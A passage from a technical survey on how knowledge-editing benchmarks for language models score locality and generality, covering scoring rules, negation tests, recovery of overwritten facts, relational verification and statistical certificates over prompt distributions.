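Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested how much editing results depend on how a benchmark scores answers. CounterFact uses multiple choice, comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers. zsRE checks whether each token of the expected answer is the most probable next token. RippleEdits and MQuAKE have the model generate text, then search it for the expected words.

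Pohl and colleagues scored the same edited models under each rule. They made 16 edits at a time and drew 2,048 examples from each dataset. The table gives accuracy on CounterFact with GPT-J. The in-context editor puts all the edits in the prompt, while the retriever includes only the four closest to the query. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute.

| Editor | Multiple choice | Most probable tokens | Search in generated text |
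|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 9.5% | 20.0% |
| MEMIT | 86.6% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| In-context | 79.4% | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Retriever | 80.0% | 36.5% | 50.5% |
| LoRA | 68.8% | 35.6% | 44.2% |

Of the four editors, MEMIT ranks first under multiple choice, third under text search and last under the token rule. These figures pool the edited prompts, paraphrases and neighbourhood prompts, so they don't isolate locality. But the neighbourhood score is a multiple-choice score, so this change in rank is a good reason to distrust rankings based on that score alone.

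Searching generated text for the expected answer can produce false matches. One prompt asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the expected answer was "Rome". The model wrote about the Italian parliament and later said that he was born in Rome, which counted as a match. In a locality test, a false match would hide damage, because an answer that wrongly placed the Louvre in Rome could still mention Paris later. Pohl and colleagues found that false matches increased once the text ran past about 30 tokens.

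A pooled score can even make editing look pointless. On RippleEdits under text search, the unedited GPT-J scored 54.3%, higher than all four editors. Part of that benchmark asks for facts the model should still know, and an unedited model gets all of those right.

Pohl and colleagues also ran the edited models on general language tasks, which is in effect another choice of preserved set. Edited and unedited models performed almost the same on most tasks, but differed on predicting the last word of a passage and on choosing a plausible ending. Of the four editors, MEMIT did the least harm on these two tasks, and LoRA, whose settings they had tuned for 16 edits, did the most.

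### Who chooses the neighbours

Ten prompts are a small sample. Even if they were drawn independently at random from the preserved set, an edit that fails on 26% of the set would pass all ten about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). Averaging over thousands of records reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct for how the prompts were selected. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report ROME's CounterFact+ score on GPT-J with a 99% confidence interval one point wide, but that interval applies only to prompts built the way theirs were.

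In practice, the rule for choosing neighbours decides what an edit has to preserve. These are some prompts that the Eiffel Tower edit should leave alone:

| Prompt | Which test would include a prompt like it? |
|---|---|
| The Louvre is in | CounterFact |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in | CounterFact+ |
| The Eiffel Tower was designed by | RippleEdits |
| The Brandenburg Gate is in | SERAC's hard set, if the encoder places it close to the edit |
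| What continent is Mount Whillans found on? | zsRE |
| Explain how photosynthesis works | none of these |

Tuning an editor on CounterFact encourages it to preserve the first row but not the fourth. For example, an edit that made the model say every landmark outside Paris is in Rome could still get a perfect neighbourhood score.

The rule can also put prompts in the preserved set that don't belong there. A database query for things located in Paris could return Le Jules Verne, a restaurant inside the Eiffel Tower. If an edit moved the tower, the restaurant would presumably move with it, but the test would require the model to keep it in Paris.

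An example in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* treats a claim as out of scope although it follows from the edit. The edit states that only 7 of the 16 teams in American football's AFC reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. The claim is that fewer than half of the teams reached it between 1995 and 2017. The second period lies within the first, so at most 7 teams reached it in that time. An editor that changed the model's verdict on the claim accordingly would lose points.

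### Bounding the difference between two networks

A proof of preservation would replace the sample of prompts with a region $X$ and bound the change in every output score $z_j$:

$$|z'_j(x) - z_j(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every } j$$

If an edit changes each score by at most $\delta$, an old answer that led by more than $2\delta$ stays on top, because its lead shrinks by at most $2\delta$. Every log-probability also changes by at most $2\delta$, so the KL divergence is at most $2\delta$. Setting $\delta = 0.05$ therefore keeps the divergence within a tolerance of $m = 0.1$. Such a bound would cover more than WARP's remain set, which is a list of points, or AlphaEdit's protected subspace, which concerns the output of a single matrix.

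Relational verification proves properties that compare two runs of a network. Tracking the difference between the runs through the layers can give tighter bounds than bounding each run separately. For example, if $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $f'(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.1)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, separate bounds put $f$ between 0 and 1 and $f'$ between 0 and 1.1. These bounds only show that $f' - f$ is between −1 and 1.1. But the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by exactly 0.1, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so $f' - f$ is between 0 and 0.1.

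An edit suits this method. If the edited layer has weights $W + D$, and $y$ and $y'$ are its inputs in the two models, the difference between its outputs is

$$(W + D)y' - Wy = W(y' - y) + Dy'$$

The two models are identical below the edited layer, so the difference between them starts as $Dy$. Above that layer the weights are the same again, and only the first term remains.

Current tools mostly address a neighbouring problem, in which one network receives two slightly different inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, present a verifier for it called SABRE. If the difference $u$ between two ReLU inputs can lie anywhere from $-1$ to $1$, the usual straight-line bounds on the difference between the outputs are

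$$\frac{u - 1}{2} \;\le\; \Delta\mathrm{ReLU} \;\le\; \frac{u + 1}{2}$$

At $u = 0$ the true difference is 0, but the bounds allow anything from −0.5 to 0.5. SABRE splits the problem into the cases $u \le 0$ and $u \ge 0$. When $u \ge 0$, the bounds become 0 and $u$, which both equal 0 at $u = 0$. SABRE repeatedly makes the split it estimates will tighten the final bound most, until it has proved every part or run out of time. Earlier verifiers split on the sign of a single ReLU's input instead of the sign of $u$.

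Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons, and allowed between seven minutes and two hours for each. A verifier that doesn't split resolved 115, and SABRE resolved another 204, so about 61% remained unresolved. SABRE did better than splitting on single ReLUs in four of the five sets of problems and worse on the fifth, a set of small colour images.

LLaMA-2-7B has 11,008 MLP units in each of its 32 layers, or about 352,000 per token. A ten-token prompt involves 3.5 million, about 370 times as many as the largest network in these tests. SABRE's rules also cover only feed-forward ReLU networks, so a language model would need new rules for attention and smooth activation functions.

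Even a verifier that scaled would need a region to check, and the embedding boxes that verifiers can handle contain only the original prompt. An editor can compute the exact divergence on that prompt, or on any list of prompts, without a verifier by running the original and edited models.

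## What do paraphrase scores in editing benchmarks establish?

Locality scores test an edit on a sample of inputs that it should not affect. Generality scores test it on rephrasings of the edited prompt, where the model should give the new answer. Benchmarks usually include only one or two rephrasings for each edit.

### How the score is calculated

Each benchmark record contains an edited prompt, a new answer $a_i$ and a set $X_i$ of rephrasings. Pohl and colleagues define an edit as general if the edited model also predicts $a_i$ for a semantically equivalent input from $X_i$. Averaged over $N$ edits, the score is

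$$\text{generality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x \in X_i} s\big(f'(x), a_i\big)$$

where $s$ is a mark between 0 and 1. On CounterFact, $s$ is 1 if the new answer is more probable than the old one. On zsRE it is the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks first, so three correct tokens out of four earn 0.75.

The version of zsRE commonly used for editing has back-translated paraphrases instead of human ones. A program translates each question into another language and back, which tends to produce a close variant. CounterFact supplies about two paraphrase prompts per record. These generally keep the subject's name and reword the rest, so they are an easier test than they appear to be. When Yan and colleagues reworded the name as well, ROME succeeded on only about 61% of prompts.

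Neither benchmark says which set of inputs its rephrasings represent. They are in effect a sample from a region that nobody has stated.

### What a sample can show

Suppose an editor does state a probability distribution $D$ over rephrasings and draws $n$ prompts from it independently. If the edited model fails on a share $q$ of the prompts in $D$, all $n$ draws pass with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

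$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

An edit with a failure rate above $q_{\max}$ would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so $q_{\max}$ is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Prompts tested, all passing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Passing both CounterFact paraphrases is weak evidence that an individual edit generalizes to other rephrasings. An edit that failed on three-quarters of its rephrasings would still pass both about one time in sixteen.

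The bound applies only to $D$. If a language model writes 59 rephrasings independently and the edit passes them all, the bound covers only what that model tends to write. An average also doesn't bound the worst case. If $D$ consists of 1,000 equally likely prompts, an edit can pass all 59 draws and still always fail on 49 of the prompts.

A benchmark that tests thousands of edits can estimate their average generality precisely, but very different patterns of failure can produce the same average. A generality of 95% might mean that every edit fails on 5% of its paraphrases, or that one edit in twenty fails on all of them. Testing two paraphrases per edit is enough to tell these cases apart. In the first case, both paraphrases fail for about 0.25% of edits if the failures are independent, compared with 5% in the second. Reporting the share of edits that fail on both would require no extra tests.

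### A perfect score for covering too much

A generality score is computed only on prompts that should get the new answer, so it can't penalise an edit for changing answers it should leave alone. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model that answered "Rome" to every prompt containing "Eiffel Tower" would pass every paraphrase that names the tower. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used negation to test for this problem in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*

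The experiment applied nine editing methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. After the edit that makes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue English, the edited model had to complete both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and the same prompt ending in "is not". The experiment was also run in reverse, with the edit trained on the "is not" prompt. The table shows how often MEMIT made Llama produce the new answer exactly.

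| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

The new answer is wrong in the second and fourth columns, so these figures should be near zero, but they are high on three of the four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, though, each of the nine methods gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated queries with Llama, so the claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong.

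Weight edits are prone to this kind of failure because "is" and "is not" come after the subject, so they don't change its key. Liu and colleagues add that the editor's objective specifies when to output "English" but not when to avoid it. They conclude that edits probably exploit shortcuts, as adversarial attacks do, rather than relying on the meaning of the sentence.

The experiment shows that a model can score almost perfectly on an edited prompt and still give the wrong answer to its negation. It doesn't establish much more, because the comparison has no row for the unedited models, which may also handle "not" badly, and the 2,000 accumulated edits could have caused some of the errors.

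They also asked edited models whether the new fact, written as a statement, was true or false. The correct answer was always "true", so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%, and one that still relied on its old knowledge would have scored close to zero. Most methods scored much lower on this test than on the edited prompt. With MEMIT on Qwen, 93.4% of CounterFact edits succeeded on the edited prompt, but the model called only 37.3% of the new statements true. On zsRE, the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%. On MQuAKE, EMMET scored higher on the true-or-false test (74.1%) than on the edited prompt (38.2%), perhaps because a model can agree with a statement without being able to produce it.

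### Scores that depend on knowing the answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts reasonable and changed how the answers were marked. They compared the usual editing evaluation with a standard question-answering test on six methods and three models, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. They used zsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions they assembled from three existing question-answering datasets. GPT-4 wrote the QAEdit rephrasings, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" for "To whom was Grete Stern married?"

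| Average generality | Usual evaluation | Question-answering test |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| CounterFact | 40.5% | 28.3% |
| QAEdit | 77.9% | 35.1% |

The two evaluations differ in four ways, and a controlled experiment on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8B changed them one at a time. It used the edited prompt itself, so a difficult paraphrase can't explain a poor result. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

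| Change to the evaluation | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual evaluation | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% |
| Feed the model its own previous tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% |
| Have GPT-4o-mini judge the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% |

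The evaluation in the third row drops teacher forcing, the practice of feeding the model the correct earlier tokens before scoring each new one. To test "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", an evaluator using teacher forcing would supply "Wilhelm Conrad" and check whether the model continues with "Röntgen", even if the model would never have begun with "Wilhelm". The evaluation in the last row also no longer cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. Edited models often continued past that point, repeating the answer or adding something false. One correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then claimed that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

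Whether such a continuation counts as a failed edit depends on the specification. Requiring a positive logit gap for "Rome" doesn't constrain the tokens after it, so a model that answers "Rome Rome Rome" meets the requirement, even though users would regard that answer as broken. An editor who cares about whole answers has to specify conditions for them, and a proof about one token won't cover those conditions.

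Not every score dropped. On CounterFact, ROME's generality with Llama-3-8B rose from 42.2% to 49.1% under the question-answering test, and MEMIT's rose from 51.6% to 55.7%. The gated editors GRACE and WISE fell the most. GRACE's score collapsed when the instructions were added, as would be expected if they pushed the prompt outside the small ball where its edit applies.

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence. Fine-tuning still gave the right answer for 40.5% of the edited questions on average. The paper reports an average of 9.3% for the other methods, but that figure appears to include fine-tuning. The printed results for the other methods alone average about 3%.

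### Old facts that come back

An edit can pass on every prompt even though the original fact remains in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for such facts in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B after ROME and MEMIT edits. They used a single binary mask for 3,000 different CounterFact edits, which sets some entries of the edited weight matrix to zero. They trained it to make the old answer more probable than the new one while changing the model's other outputs as little as possible.

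They then tried each mask on edits it hadn't been trained on. The edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases before masking and in 68% to 82% of held-out edits after it, depending on the model and method. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the entries in the edited matrix. Applying the mask before making the edits cut editing success from 98% to 38%.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. Their analysis suggests that an edit writes an unusually strong signal that later layers attend to too much. The mask recovered facts from held-out edits, so it had not simply memorised old answers. But those edits come from the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask may work less well for other kinds of fact.

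This result doesn't contradict a high generality score, because nobody applies the mask to a deployed model. A condition on a model's inputs and outputs holds for one fixed set of weights, and the mask changes the weights. The result matters if someone later fine-tunes or compresses the edited model, because the old answer may then return on prompts where the edit used to work. Any guarantee over an input region would have to be checked again after such a change.

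### Defending and repairing the benchmarks

It is reasonable for the usual scoring rules to compare two answers or supply the earlier tokens, because this separates the effect of the edit from the model's general weaknesses, such as rambling. Inflated scores can still rank methods correctly. Pohl and colleagues found that different scoring rules mostly produced the same ranking of editors, with a few exceptions, including MEMIT's fall on CounterFact.

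The ranking defence fails for the gated editors, though. GRACE is nearly perfect in the top row of the last table and useless in the bottom row, while ROME keeps more than half its score from one row to the other. Someone who picks an editor by the usual score could end up with the one that works least often in practice.

Researchers have improved the benchmarks in stages. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because unedited models already gave high scores to many of the zsRE answers. Yang and colleagues have the model write its own answer and stop on its own, and they checked GPT-4o-mini's verdicts against human judgments. They say their results prove that the problems exist but don't survey all methods, and they left out editors that add text to the prompt. Liu and colleagues call their negation and true/false tests a starting point, and warn that passing them wouldn't show that an edit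 rests on real semantics.

These repairs make each verdict more trustworthy but don't add test prompts for each edit. QAEdit has one rephrased prompt per record, so even if an edit passes and the verdict is correct, the 95% confidence upper bound on that edit's failure rate is 95%.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

A line of work on certifying unedited language models starts by stating the distribution. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, point out that there are too many possible prompts to check, and that attacks always find some on which a model misbehaves. They therefore ask how probable good behaviour is. For a distribution $D$ and a test of whether an answer is acceptable, a certificate is a pair of bounds on

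$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\text{the model's answer to } x \text{ is acceptable}\big]$$

that hold with a stated confidence.

The distribution takes the form of a program that generates random prompts. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, build theirs from a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities and whose links are relations between them. For general knowledge, each specification fixes a starting entity, and the program then generates a prompt as follows:

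1. Choose a path length between two and five nodes, then a random path of that length through the graph.
2. Choose a question template and random aliases for the entity and the relations.
3. Add a passage about each entity on the path. In the harder version, add distracting passages as well and shuffle the order.

The model has to pick the entity at the end of the path from several options. The program draws 250 prompts, counts the $k$ correct answers, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval. The lower end is the success probability $p$ at which $k$ or more correct answers would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the $p$ at which $k$ or fewer would. If 240 of 250 answers are correct, the interval runs from 92.8% to 98.1%. If all 250 are correct, it runs from 98.5% to 100%.

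Averaged over 50 starting entities, GPT-4o's interval was 80% to 89% without distractions and 62% to 74% with them. A fixed test with one wording per entity and relation, and no distractions, gave 88%. Like the editing benchmarks, the fixed test overstated how well the model would handle messier prompts. Each certificate took 10 to 20 minutes to generate.

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, turn the approach into a programming language for writing such distributions. Its sampling commands produce independent draws from the same distribution. The interval is valid only if the draws meet this condition, and an ad hoc script can easily get it wrong. They mention later certificates of the same kind for harmful multi-turn conversations and for an agent's choice of tools. They argue that statistical certification gives the strongest guarantees attainable for real deployments. This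 claim is too broad for edits, because running all 216 prompts of the earlier substitution set proves the result for every one of them.

A model that samples its answers may respond differently each time, which adds uncertainty beyond the choice of prompts. If the answer is a single token, such as "Rome", one run gives its exact probability. For longer answers, *BEAVER* (2025) explores the tree of possible outputs and computes sound bounds on the probability that a response satisfies a property. Combining these bounds with sampled prompts gives a certificate in which only the choice of prompts is random.

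### Certifying the Eiffel Tower edit

These certificates need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they would also work on an edited model. An editor could write a program that chooses one of six names for the Eiffel Tower, one of 30 sentence forms for asking which city it is in, and one of 1,000 opening passages. If every choice is equally likely, the program defines 180,000 equally likely prompts.

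If the edited model answers "Rome" on 299 independent draws, the editor can state with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of the 180,000 prompts. This still allows nearly 1,800 failures, which may be concentrated in one kind of prompt. For example, an edit that always fails for one particular name in one particular sentence form would fail on one prompt in 180, yet it would pass all 299 draws about 19% of the time.

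The editor can limit such gaps by sampling each name separately. If all 94 draws pass for each of the six names (564 draws in total), the editor can be 95% confident that all six failure rates are below 5%, for rare names as well as common ones. Grouping by sentence form as well would require far more draws, because there are 180 combinations of name and form.

The editor also has to finish the edit before drawing the prompts. If a prompt fails and the editor adjusts the edit until that prompt passes, the same 299 prompts no longer provide the bound, because the edit now depends on them. If an editor certifies 2,000 edits separately at 95% confidence, the expected number of false certificates could be as high as 100.

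### Compared with a guarantee over every input

Running all 180,000 prompts would take about 600 times as many runs as the 299 draws, but it could prove that the edit works on every one. The number of draws needed for a given bound doesn't depend on the size of the set, so 299 draws would give the same 1% bound for a program that could generate $10^{17}$ prompts, too many to enumerate. The bound also doesn't require a verifier that can handle attention, so it applies to models of any size.

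A statistical certificate, unlike a guarantee over every input, depends on how often people use each prompt. Suppose the failure rate on $D$ is at most 1%, and no prompt is more than ten times as common among real users as it is in $D$. The failure rate among users is then at most 10%. The certificate gives no bound for questions that $D$ never generates. Someone looking for a failure can also keep choosing the prompts that break the edit, however rare they are in $D$.
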